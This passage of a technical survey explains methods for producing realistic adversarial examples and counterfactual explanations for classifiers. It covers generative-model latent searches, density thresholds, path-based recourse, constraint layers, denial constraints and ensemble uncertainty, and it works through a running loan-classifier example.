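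In a pilot study, people judged whether the digits looked handwritten and whether the sentences were grammatical. The table shows their judgments and the average distance between the old and new codes. LeNet is a small neural network. LSTM is a network that processes a sentence in order, and TreeLSTM is one that processes it by its grammatical structure.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean change to the code | Judged natural |
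|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.5% | 1.24 | 88% |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.7% | 1.61 | 71% |
| Sentences | Averaged word vectors | 62.0% | 0.12 | not asked |
| Sentences | LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% |
| Sentences | TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% |

More accurate classifiers needed larger changes, and Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern across 80 digit classifiers. They suggest using the distance to compare classifiers when there are no labelled data. The last column is a reason for caution, because the search went further and its results looked less natural when a classifier was harder to fool. The search had no distance limit and never checked the true label. Some distant results may therefore have belonged to another class, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and a perfect classifier would change its answer only in such cases.

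Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original input altogether. Their GAN's generator takes a class label as well as a code, and an auxiliary classifier learns to recognise the classes of its outputs. The search starts from a random code z⁰ and minimises the sum of three terms:

- −log f(target class), which is small when the attacked classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants;
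- a penalty on each number of the code that moves more than ε from its value in z⁰;
- −log c(intended class), which is small when the auxiliary classifier c still recognises the class the generator was told to draw.

The penalty on distance is there for variety. Without it, searches from different starting codes might all end at the same picture.

Because there is no original picture to take a true label from, Song and colleagues paid people to label the generated pictures. Five workers labelled each one, with the option of saying that it showed none of the classes, and the majority answer became its label. On real digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

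They first attacked two classifiers of digits whose training comes with a proof of robustness. The proofs guarantee that attacks changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, succeed on no more than 35.0% of training pictures for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Of the generated pictures that fooled the classifiers, people assigned 86.6% and 88.8%, respectively, to the intended class. The proofs still hold because they cover only small changes to existing pictures. Against adversarially trained classifiers of digits, house numbers and faces, between 84.2% and 91.1% of the attacks succeeded.

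Agreement was below average for pictures intended as a 1. People agreed with the intended label in only 48.3% and 57.3% of cases, even though the search had rewarded agreement from the auxiliary classifier. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes more generally that such agreement does not ensure a picture looks realistic to people. When workers saw a generated digit next to a real one, they identified the generated one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the picture instead had pixel changes large enough to make it about as successful an attack, they identified it 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The generated digits were therefore more realistic than the altered ones, but still distinguishable from real ones.

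### Counterfactual explanations with REVISE

A counterfactual search can use the same decoder with a different objective. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, proposed a method called REVISE, which encodes a person's data and then takes gradient steps in z to minimise

L(f(dec(z)), wanted decision) + λ · d(x, dec(z))

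It stops when the decision changes. The objective resembles that of Wachter and colleagues, except that the candidate must come out of the decoder.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on records of credit card clients whom a classifier expected to default. They compared it with a method by Ustun and colleagues that edits the inputs of a linear classifier directly. The direct method changed a median of 2 attributes and REVISE changed 9. In one case, the direct method raised a client's last payment from 80 to 6,010 and changed the client's marital status. REVISE spread the change over the client's bills, payments and months overdue. Part of the difference arises because the decoder regenerates every attribute and reproduces few of them exactly.

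The changes REVISE proposed were sometimes inconsistent with each other. For the same client and a neural network classifier, it proposed a highest bill over the last six months of 1,549 and a most recent bill of 2,060. No real client could have both, since the most recent bill is one of the six. Joshi and colleagues note this contradiction. The VAE had learned roughly how the attributes vary together, but not that the highest bill can't be lower than the most recent one.

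They also used REVISE to look for bias in two classifiers that label hair as black or blond. Starting from photographs of faces, they searched for a change of hair colour, then used a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had also changed. Apparent gender changed in 17% of cases for one hair classifier and 43% for the other. According to the main text, the second had been trained only on black-haired men and blond women, which would explain the difference. The appendix swaps the two training sets, but the second classifier's lower accuracy on ordinary photographs (92% against 99%) fits the main text.

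The 17% is harder to interpret because most blond people in the photographs are women, and the VAE learned from the same photographs. Some of the changes in apparent gender may therefore come from the decoder, which has learned to associate blond hair with female faces. Comparing the two classifiers is more informative than either figure alone, because both searches used the same decoder.

### Choosing the model and its limits

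VAEs tend to produce blurry images. GANs usually produce sharper ones, but they are hard to train, and Zhao and colleagues had to balance the capacities of the generator, the discriminator and the inverter. They got better results when they further adjusted the inverter's code for each input while holding the generator fixed. The VAE-GAN is a compromise between VAEs and GANs, and some newer searches use a diffusion model instead.

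The size of the latent code determines which errors the search can find. The lender's one-number decoder produces only points on the line, where the classifier is always right, so a search with it would find no errors. Suppose we add a second latent number for real applicants' scatter around the line. Both numbers measure distance in standard deviations, which are 1 for incomes along the line and 0.05 for the scatter around it. The point nearest to (0, 0) in latent space where the classifier's decision changes is then about (0.81, 0.85). It is only half a standard deviation off the line, so such an applicant is ordinary. The classifier approves this applicant, who would not repay, and the one-number search would miss that error.

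A longer code also lets more of the gradient through. The two-number decoder can reach every point in the plane, so it blocks no direction completely, but moving 0.05 across the line takes as large a step in the latent space as moving 1 along it. This helps keep the search near the line only if the search limits or penalizes latent distance. Otherwise, it could still reach any point, however unrealistic.

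Whether to fit one model per class depends on the purpose. Separate models suit adversarial examples, but they require labelled data and enough examples of every class. Song and colleagues instead used a single GAN that takes the label as an input. A counterfactual usually has to move from one class to another, so REVISE used one model for all classes and trained it without labels. *OMG-ATTACK* (Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano, 2023) used neither labels nor a latent search. It trained a network to produce changes to the input directly, and a discriminator penalised results that did not look like real data.

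Limiting the change to the code keeps the result near the original, though a change of 0.3 may alter one picture slightly and another a great deal. Limiting the code itself keeps the search among codes like those the decoder was trained on. An input with an unusual code needs both limits, because even a small change could move it into a region where the decoder works poorly. For counterfactuals, a fixed limit on the change can exclude the counterfactual being sought. The lender's applicant at (0, 0) has to move 1.41 along the line, so REVISE's penalty on distance is more suitable than a bound of 0.3.

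### Reconstruction error

Encoding an input and decoding it again rarely gives back exactly the same input. The search therefore compares x with an output that already differed from it before the search began. If f stands for the classifier's score, the total change in the score has two parts:

f(dec(z + ζ)) − f(x) = [f(dec(z + ζ)) − f(dec(z))] + [f(dec(z)) − f(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of the search, and the second is the effect of the decoder.

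Suppose an applicant to the lender declares an income of 1.06 and has bank records showing 1.00. The score is −4.24 + 5 − 1 = −0.24, so the classifier refuses the loan. The one-number encoder averages the two figures, and the decoder returns (1.03, 1.03). This reconstruction scores 0.03, so the classifier approves it before the search starts. If it were reported as a counterfactual, the applicant would be advised to declare 0.03 less and bank 0.03 more, the same absurd advice the latent search was meant to prevent.

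REVISE's results on the credit data suggest that this can happen on a large scale. For the linear classifier, Joshi and colleagues varied λ from 0.00001 to 10. The average movement in latent space rose from about 0.007 to 0.48, but the average distance between the client's record and the proposed one stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. Since this distance hardly changed as the search moved further, it was probably reconstruction error that was present from the start.

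Classifying dec(enc(x)) before searching tests for this. If the decision already differs from the decision on x, the case should not count as a success of the search. Even if the decision is unchanged, the reconstruction may have moved the input most of the way to the boundary. Comparing the scores of the original, the reconstruction and the final result shows how much the reconstruction and the search each contributed. For the face photographs, Joshi and colleagues showed the original next to its reconstruction, followed by the intermediate pictures, so a reader can see which changes came first. Song and colleagues' attack avoids the problem because it has no original to reconstruct.

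### Widening the generator's range

A generator may also be unable to produce the realistic input that the search needs. Song and colleagues tried to extend the generator's range by adding a little noise to the generated picture and adjusting the noise along with the latent code. The success rate rose from 84.2% to 91.6% on house numbers, fell from 91.1% to 86.7% on faces and hardly changed on digits. The noise can take any direction in pixel space, so it brings back the off-manifold changes that the generator had filtered out, but only up to a fixed size.

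Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, address both the narrow range and the reconstruction error. They add the difference between two decoded pictures to the untouched original:

result = x + dec(z′) − dec(z)

where z is the code of x and z′ the code that the search has reached. A chord is the straight line between the two decoded pictures. When z′ equals z, the result is exactly x, so the search starts without any reconstruction error. For the applicant at (1.06, 1.00), the chord adds the same amount to both figures, and the decision changes at (1.30, 1.24). This is sensible advice to earn more.

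The attacker sees only the classifier's final answer and has to find the decision boundary by trial and error. After 5,000 queries to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the adversarial images had an average structural similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The same kind of search over pixels reached 0.824. These figures measure how close the images are to the originals, not how realistic they look.

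Khine and colleagues prove that the set of all chords has at most 2k dimensions when the code has k numbers, and they describe this as doubling the search space. However, 2k is only an upper limit. The chords of a straight line, for example, still form a line. Any one search also fixes x and z and varies only z′, so the possible results form a copy of the decoder's surface, shifted by x − dec(z), with at most k dimensions. The improvement therefore probably comes from removing the reconstruction error rather than from additional directions.

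The shifted copy may also lie off the data manifold. The difference x − dec(z) contains the details of the original that the decoder did not reproduce, such as the texture along an edge. If the search moves the edge, the formula still adds the texture where the edge used to be.

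## Bounding the density and adding explicit rules

A developer can also search in the input space and accept only candidates where the estimated density of the data exceeds a threshold. The region above that threshold is the estimated manifold. No decoder rebuilds the input, so there is no reconstruction error, and features the search doesn't change keep their exact values. Some records also have to obey logical rules that a density model learns badly, and the developer has to add those rules separately.

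### Gaussian mixtures

Artelt and Hammer, who proposed the density constraint, needed a density model simple enough for fast and reliable optimisation. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the training examples of the target class. It describes the data as m bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₘN(x | μₘ, Σₘ)

Here πⱼ is the share of the data in cluster j, μⱼ is the cluster's centre, and the matrix Σⱼ gives its width and orientation.

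The region where this sum exceeds a threshold δ can be curved or in several pieces, and a search inside it can get stuck at a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Artelt and Hammer therefore replace the sum with its largest term, p̂(x). The two are related by

p̂(x) ≤ p(x) ≤ m · p̂(x)

The left-hand inequality guarantees that any point with p̂(x) ≥ δ also has a mixture density of at least δ. The right-hand inequality implies that the approximation wrongly rejects only points with a mixture density between δ and mδ.

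For a single cluster, taking logarithms turns the condition into

(x − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x − μⱼ) ≤ rⱼ²

where rⱼ² collects the constants. This is a solid ellipsoid around the cluster's centre. An ellipsoid is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the distance measure and the classifier's decision region are convex too, every local minimum is also the global one. The program solves one such problem for each cluster and keeps the solution closest to the original input. This works for linear classifiers and decision trees but not for neural networks.

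Artelt and Hammer tested the method on five small datasets and scored the resulting counterfactuals with a different density estimate, which places a small bump on every training example. For a linear classifier of iris flowers, the constraint raised the median log-density from −34.6 to −0.75, and the median distance from the original rose from 1.8 to 4.1. On house prices, the log-density barely changed (−39.5 to −38.1), although the distance nearly doubled. The method guarantees a minimum density only under the fitted mixture, and the density may be lower under another estimate of the same data.

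Without the constraint, the linear classifier and the decision tree had different counterfactuals on handwritten digits. Adding the constraint made them almost identical, as the paper's theorem predicts for classifiers that are accurate enough near the input.

### Normalizing flows

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, replaced the mixture with a normalizing flow, which can fit more complicated shapes. Their method, PPCEF, gives up convexity and uses ordinary gradient descent on

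d(x, x′) + λ · (ℓᵥ + ℓₚ)

with ℓᵥ = max(0.5 + ε − P(y′ | x′), 0)
and ℓₚ = max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)

P(y′ | x′) is the classifier's probability for the wanted class, and p(x′ | y′) is the flow's density for that class. The term ℓᵥ is positive until the classifier just favours the wanted class, and ℓₚ is positive until the density reaches the threshold. Once both are zero, only the distance matters. The more usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the classifier's confidence rises, and it pushed the counterfactuals further away. On the law-student data, the average total change was 0.97 with cross-entropy and 0.37 with ℓᵥ.

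Because the constraints are now penalties, λ has to be large. With λ = 1, fewer than half of the counterfactuals on two datasets got the desired decision. Wielopolski and colleagues used λ = 100, and their counterfactuals met both constraints almost every time.

In a comparison with other methods on seven numerical datasets, at least 99% of PPCEF's results for a linear classifier reached the density threshold on every dataset. For Artelt and Hammer's method, the share was between 0% and 40%, and it found no counterfactuals on Heloc, a set of credit records with 23 features. This test favours PPCEF because it used the same flow that PPCEF optimises to score the results, while the older method had bounded a different density. A separate outlier score also favoured PPCEF on five datasets, but PPCEF's average outlier score was extremely high on Heloc and one other dataset. The more plausible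 results again required larger changes to the inputs. On the law data, the average change was 0.37 for PPCEF, compared with 0.20 for Artelt and Hammer's method.

### Choosing the threshold

Both methods set δ to the median density of the training examples in the target class, so about half of the real examples in that class would count as implausible. This strict threshold pushes counterfactuals towards the middle of the class and away from unusual but genuine cases.

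The lender's classifier, with its score of −4x₁ + 5x₂ − 1, shows how much the answer depends on the threshold. Let t be the distance moved along the line x₂ = x₁ and s the distance moved off it, towards higher banked income. The classifier then approves when

t + 9s ≥ √2

Moving one unit off the line counts as much toward approval as moving nine units along it, so the search for the nearest approval makes s as large as the bound allows. For an applicant at (0, 0), a bound of 2 standard deviations (0.05 each) gives s = 0.10 and t = 1.41 − 0.90 = 0.51, for a total distance of 0.52.

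| Largest deviation allowed | Nearest approval (declared, banked) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No bound | (−0.10, 0.12) | 0.156 |
| 2 standard deviations | (0.29, 0.43) | 0.52 |
| 1 standard deviation | (0.65, 0.72) | 0.97 |
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.41 |

A bound of 2 standard deviations from the line includes about 95% of real applicants, but the search still returns someone with an income of about 0.36 who would not repay. A bound of 1 standard deviation excludes about a third of real applicants, and the search still returns someone who would not repay. In both cases the search goes to the edge of the permitted region, where the classifier's error is largest. Tightening the bound makes the errors more realistic, but they disappear only when the bound is zero, which excludes practically everyone.

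These bounds limit only the deviation from the line. A threshold on the full density of all applicants would also penalize unusual incomes, and it can leave no solution. If incomes have a standard deviation of 1 along the line, the approved point with the highest density is (0.81, 0.85), which is 1.29 standard deviations from the centre of the data. Half of all applicants are within 1.18, so a threshold at the median density would exclude every approved point. Using the density of only those who repaid avoids this problem, because that density is highest where incomes are above 1, but it hides the errors shown in the table.

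### Moving only through observed records

A counterfactual can be in a dense region and still be out of reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary, which may be hard without first improving their skills. Their method looks for a route to the new decision that passes through people already in the data:

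1. Treat every training record as a node, and link two records if they are close enough.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length times −log of the density at its midpoint.
3. Remove links that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger.
4. Mark as targets the records that the classifier accepts with enough confidence and whose density exceeds a threshold.
5. Find the cheapest path from the applicant's record to any target.

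Rules are easy to add. If an applicant refuses to consider a divorce, the links that involve one can be removed from a personal copy of the graph. Giving each kind of change a personal weight requires a new graph. In a test on handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to an 8 passed through gradually changing 0s.

For the logarithm in step 2, Poyiadzi and colleagues assume a density estimate between 0 and 1, but a density can exceed 1. On the lender's line it reaches about 3.2 at average incomes, which would make the weight negative, and their shortest-path algorithm cannot handle negative weights. Dividing all densities by a constant fixes this, but it also adds the same amount to the weight of every unit of length, so the choice of constant affects how far the path will detour to stay among dense data.

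Using real records ensures that the result is possible, but the classifier may still be wrong about it. For example, an applicant at (0.85, 0.90) would have an ordinary record, and the lender's classifier would approve them with a score of 0.1, but they would not repay. The path also connects different people at one moment, which is weak evidence that any one of them could move along it.

The nearest real record may also be far away. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) replaced unrealistic candidates with the closest real record that had the same unchangeable features. On the datasets with such features, this failed in 10–20% of cases. Where it succeeded, the distance was 63–197% greater than with their own method, which can construct new records. They add that explaining one person's decision with another person's record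 may breach the other person's privacy.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a common implementation of FACE needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records (900 million entries for 30,000 records), so it uses only a sample. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) first finds a counterfactual and then builds a small graph leading to it. Each link must exceed the density threshold either at every point or on average, and the average version can cross an empty gap if the data on both sides are dense enough. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) takes the density from a Bayesian network, a model of which features depend on which, and adds up the negative log-likelihood along the path.

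### When a high density is misleading

All these methods assume that inputs unlike the data get a low density, which is often false for flexible models of images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured its likelihood (the density it assigns) for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph. A threshold at the median likelihood of the training photographs would therefore accept the house numbers.

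VAEs and another kind of generative model had the same problem, as did a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The problem was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. For a simplified kind of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap in likelihood by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the failure is most likely when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. This is a concern for counterfactual search, because a search that maximizes likelihood could probably raise it by smoothing away detail.

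A more basic problem is that density depends on the scale used. Suppose the logarithms of incomes follow a normal curve centred on £40,000. On the logarithmic scale, £20,000 and £80,000 are equally far from the centre and have equal density. Measured in pounds, the density at £20,000 is four times that at £80,000, because the same step on the logarithmic scale covers four times as many pounds at the higher income. A threshold could therefore accept both incomes on one scale and only the lower one on the other. Le Lan and Dinh made the general argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). A reversible change of coordinates can even make the density the same everywhere, so even a perfect density model is not enough to identify unusual inputs, and someone has to choose coordinates in which equal steps are meaningful.

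The point with the highest density may also be unlike any real sample. Consider 784 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where they are all zero, but the squared length of a sample averages 784, so nearly all samples are about 28 from that point. A rule that only requires a high enough density still accepts the point at zero, because the density there is about 10¹⁷⁰ times as high as at a typical sample.

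In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) responded with a test that flags inputs whose likelihood is too high or too low to be typical of the training data. The test detected the foreign data in several of the difficult cases. In a counterfactual search, this would mean adding an upper limit to the density. The permitted region around a cluster would then be a hollow shell, which is not convex, so Artelt and Hammer's method could not use it directly. An unrealistic input whose likelihood falls between the limits would still pass.

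Another reply looks at the local dimension, the number of directions in which the model's samples vary around a point. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on a square of area 1, and the rest on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. The density is about 1 in the square and 10 in the strip, but only one sample in a thousand falls in the strip. A thin region can therefore have a high density but contain little probability. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues used this in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) to explain why models almost never generate the foreign images to which they assign high likelihood. They propose treating an input as foreign if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is unusually small. The check requires an estimate of local dimension, and such estimates vary widely between methods.

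Recent counterfactual methods have not settled on any of these replies. *CounterFlow* (2026) keeps the plain density threshold. Other methods take a related quantity, the energy, from the classifier itself. In *P2CE*, de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026) use an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separates unusual points from the rest in few steps. It works with any classifier and can sometimes rule out a candidate after only some of its features have been chosen. They also explain that the test belongs inside the search, because a program that first finds the best counterfactuals and then deletes the outliers can miss a realistic one that was displaced by an unrealistic one ranked higher.

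The evidence against likelihood comes mainly from images with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For a table with a few continuous features, a density bound is easier to check and probably more reliable, as long as the features are on sensible scales.

### Language-model probability for text

Sentences are discrete, so they have probabilities rather than densities, and the problem of units does not arise. A language model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and multiplying these estimates gives an estimate for the whole text. A counterfactual search can blank out some words, use a model to fill the gaps, and keep an edit if it changes the classifier's output and the new text is probable enough.

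A plain threshold on a text's probability favours deletion. If every token has a probability of 0.1, removing two makes the text 100 times as probable. Averaging the log-probability per token largely removes this bias, but it can still favour bland or repetitive wording, the textual equivalent of a likely but untypical point. Comparing the edited text's score with the original's also helps keep a text on a rare subject from failing merely because of its subject.

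None of this checks what the text means. "She was born in 1990 and retired in 1985" is fluent but describes something impossible. A fluent edit may also change the true label, in which case it isn't an adversarial example.

### Rules that generators break

Generated records can contradict themselves. In a hospital record, the highest haemoglobin level must be at least as high as the lowest. A generator that has learned both distributions and their correlation can still produce a highest level slightly below the lowest, and a smooth density model barely penalises this. Rules that require fields to add up to an exact total are even harder to satisfy, since an error of any size breaks them. If a generator satisfies each of 30 independent rules 97% of the time, only about 40% of its records satisfy all of them.

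In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested five generators on six datasets, each with between 4 and 31 known rules. On WiDS, a medical dataset, more than 96% of the records from each of four generators broke at least one rule, as did 78% of those from the fifth. On a set of loan data, every record from one generator broke a rule. On a dataset of web addresses, the rates were 3–11%. A developer could discard the invalid records and generate more, but that is impractical when nearly all of them are invalid.

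Stoian and colleagues instead add a constraint layer, which repairs each record the generator produces so that it satisfies linear inequalities such as "highest ≥ lowest". The layer processes the features one at a time, in an order the user chooses. For each feature, it calculates the range the rules allow given the features already processed, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest end.

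The layer must not fix an early feature at a value that makes it impossible for a later one to satisfy the rules. Suppose the rules require the highest level to be at least the lowest, and the lowest to be above 5, but the generator gives 3 for both. If the layer accepted 3 as the highest level, no lowest level could satisfy both rules. Before generation starts, the method combines the rules to eliminate the later features. Here, that yields a new rule that the highest level must exceed 5. The layer then raises both values to just above 5. Stoian and colleagues prove that the layer's output always satisfies the rules if they don't contradict each other.

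The order affects the result. If a record has a highest level of 12 and a lowest of 14, the layer changes the lowest to 12 or the highest to 14, depending on which comes first. The contradictory bills that REVISE proposed would require the same choice. Either repair changes an input to the classifier, so the search has to check the decision again.

Linear inequalities can't express "either-or" rules, because the region they allow is always convex. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) extended the layer to rules such as "if the postcode is 98004 or 98005, the price is above $400,000". The allowed values of a feature can then form several separate intervals, and the layer moves a disallowed value to the nearest permitted endpoint. On the house data with this rule, every record from all five generators broke at least one rule. Enforcing only the linear rules left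 violation rates of 2.6% to 100%, and the new layer reduced them to zero. The order of the features again matters, since the layer can repair a cheap house in 98004 by raising its price or by changing its postcode.

The repairs are fast. The average time for 1,000 records rose from 0.05–0.15 seconds to 0.10–0.22 seconds. Both layers can be used during training, so the generator can adapt to the repairs. When the generator was trained with the linear layer, classifiers trained on its synthetic data usually performed slightly better on real data. When Stoian and colleagues added the layer only after training, performance hardly changed. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) builds the rules into the steps of a diffusion model rather than filtering its output.

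Constraint layers can also keep adversarial records valid. According to *2b. Constrained Adversarial DGMs (C-AdvDGMs)*, a summary of such experiments, the layer consistently raised the success rate of generators' attacks. But only one of four generators was competitive, and attacks that used gradients or direct search often beat it.

Satisfying the rules does not make an input realistic. Suppose the lender adds a rule that the declared and banked incomes may differ by at most 0.1. The nearest approved point to (0, 0) is then (0.5, 0.6), at a distance of 0.78. Approving it is still a mistake, because a person with that income would not repay. The search has gone to the edge of what the rule allows, as it does with a density threshold.

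### Denial constraints

The method of Asael and colleagues applies explicit rules to the counterfactual search itself. These rules are denial constraints, which state that certain facts can't all be true together. A constraint may concern a single record, for example that nobody under 17 has a doctorate, or it may compare the new record with every record in the data. In one rule for New York property, if two homes are of the same type, the one with more bedrooms and more bathrooms can't have the smaller floor area.

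The search starts with DiCE, an existing method that finds several varied counterfactuals but doesn't enforce the rules. A solver then replaces each result with the nearest record that satisfies every rule and keeps the unchangeable features fixed. If the classifier still gives the new decision, the program keeps the record. Otherwise, it runs DiCE again from that record.

In one example, the classifier predicts that a Manhattan flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet is priced below $1 million. DiCE generates a counterfactual that enlarges it to 1,750 square feet. This breaks the floor-area rule, because the data contain flats with more bedrooms and bathrooms but less space. The solver then cuts the area to 704 square feet, but this brings the predicted price back below $1 million. After another round, the method returns a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568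 square feet.

Asael and colleagues tested the method on ten records from each of four datasets. Its counterfactuals never broke the rules it was given. The table compares the method with DiCE. The last two columns show two measures of how varied the counterfactuals for one record are: the diversity score used in the main results and the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals.

| Data | DiCE results that broke a rule | Change in distance from the original | Change in diversity score | Change in average pairwise distance |
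|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 100% | up to +10% | −1.7% | −26% |
| New York housing | 97.1% | −36% to −45% | −7% | −45% |
| Tax | 100% | up to +10% | −0.6% | −3% |
| Census | 55.9% | up to +31% | 0% | +2% |

The loss of diversity looks small in the main score because that score can't exceed 1 and is already close to 1 for moderately different counterfactuals. Measured by pairwise distance, the options became much more alike on two datasets. This may be unavoidable if the varied options that DiCE offered were impossible. The method also took between 1.1 and 10.5 times as long as DiCE. Finding the nearest record that satisfies the rules is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Using the solver directly took more than five hours on the census data, while the optimised version took about five minutes.

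On the Adult data, Asael and colleagues also tested four existing methods meant to produce plausible counterfactuals, two of them based on VAEs. Every valid result broke at least one rule. Each method produced only three to ten results, but they agree with the findings on generators that closeness to the data does not ensure consistency.

The quality of the rules limits the method. The flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom satisfies all of them, but few buyers would call it realistic. Rules can also be too strict. In the same example, because one three-bedroom flat has only 704 square feet, no flat with one bedroom and one bathroom can be larger than that. For the census data, a program found 2,566 rules that hold, and Asael and colleagues used a random 200 of them, so a result that breaks none of those 200 might still break some of the others.

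Language models can suggest rules from the descriptions of a table's columns. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) tests each suggested rule against the whole table before enforcing it. A rule that passes may still hold only by coincidence in that table, and the models may miss rules that matter. They also depend on good column descriptions, which many real tables lack.

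## Using the classifier's own energy and uncertainty

Latent-space searches and density bounds keep a search near the data. A third approach uses the classifier's own outputs to keep the search where the classifier is reliable, which is a different region. For example, the lender's classifier, with its score of −4x₁ + 5x₂ − 1, wrongly approves the ordinary applicant at (0.85, 0.90). It correctly approves an applicant at (3, 3), whose income is higher than that of all but about one in 90,000 applicants. A density threshold could easily accept the first applicant and reject the second.

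Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities, and the standard formula is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For the lender's classifier, this formula gives the first applicant a 52% chance of repaying and the second 88%, so confidence is the better guide here. But it also gives 98% to an applicant at (0, 1), who declares an average income and banks a much higher one. That point is 14 standard deviations off the line, and no real applicant is near it. A method that relies on the classifier therefore has to discount high confidence in regions without data.

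### Disagreement within an ensemble

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Costabello and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises where the classes overlap, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises from having too few examples, so it should be higher far from the training data. A counterfactual with little of either should be unambiguous and realistic.

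To estimate both, they train an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. They average the networks' probabilities for each class y into p̄(y) and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y)

which is low only if the networks are confident and agree with each other.

On the lender's data, training barely constrains k in the score x₁ − 1 + k(x₂ − x₁), so two separately trained classifiers might end up with k = 5 and k = −5. They agree everywhere on the line x₂ = x₁. For the unrealistic applicant at (0, 1), their scores are 4 and −6, which give probabilities of 98% and 0.2%. The average is 49%, so the ensemble is no longer confident about this applicant.

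Entropy is zero when the ensemble gives the target class a probability of 1. Schut and colleagues use this to prove that minimising the ordinary classification loss also minimises the entropy, so they need no separate penalty. Their search, adapted from an adversarial attack, repeatedly changes the feature with the most effect and stops when the ensemble's average probability for the target class passes a threshold.

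Schut and colleagues scored realism by comparing two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class. A score below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual better. Their method scored 0.98 on handwritten digits, 0.89 on tumour measurements and 0.85 on Boston house prices. A rival method whose search needs an autoencoder scored 1.12, 2.81 and 2.55, although they could not reproduce its published result on the tumour data. Their score for digits is barely below 1, and the generated digits had rougher pen strokes than real ones because the search changes single pixels.

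*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) proposes defining most of the desirable properties of a counterfactual in terms of uncertainty. It splits the ensemble's entropy into the average of the networks' separate entropies, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, which measures epistemic uncertainty. For the lender's two classifiers, the total is about 1 bit at both (1, 1) and (0, 1). At (1, 1) it is all aleatoric, because both classifiers predict 50%. At (0, 1) about 0.92 bits are epistemic, because the classifiers make confident, opposite predictions. The split therefore distinguishes the realistic borderline case at (1, 1) from the unrealistic one at (0, 1), which the total cannot do. In this framework, a plausible counterfactual has almost no epistemic uncertainty, and a robust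 one has little total uncertainty throughout its neighbourhood.

Sokol and colleagues tested two versions of a search on nine tabular datasets, using ensembles of 20 networks. The version based only on uncertainty usually produced the desired decision but did poorly on plausibility and closeness. Adding an ordinary distance penalty raised plausibility to about DiCE's level. Sokol and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the plausibility measure, which depends on distance. Even so, uncertainty alone evidently did not keep the search close to the data.

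### High confidence far from the data

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. If the lender's two classifiers had k = 5 and k = 6, they would give the applicant at (0, 1) probabilities of 98% and 99%, and the ensemble would be wrong with high confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this overconfidence is built into ReLU networks, a common type whose units pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. A point that moves outward in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there the gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to the distance, and the confidence approaches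 100%. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens in almost every direction.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. For images, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise that an attacker has altered to raise the confidence.

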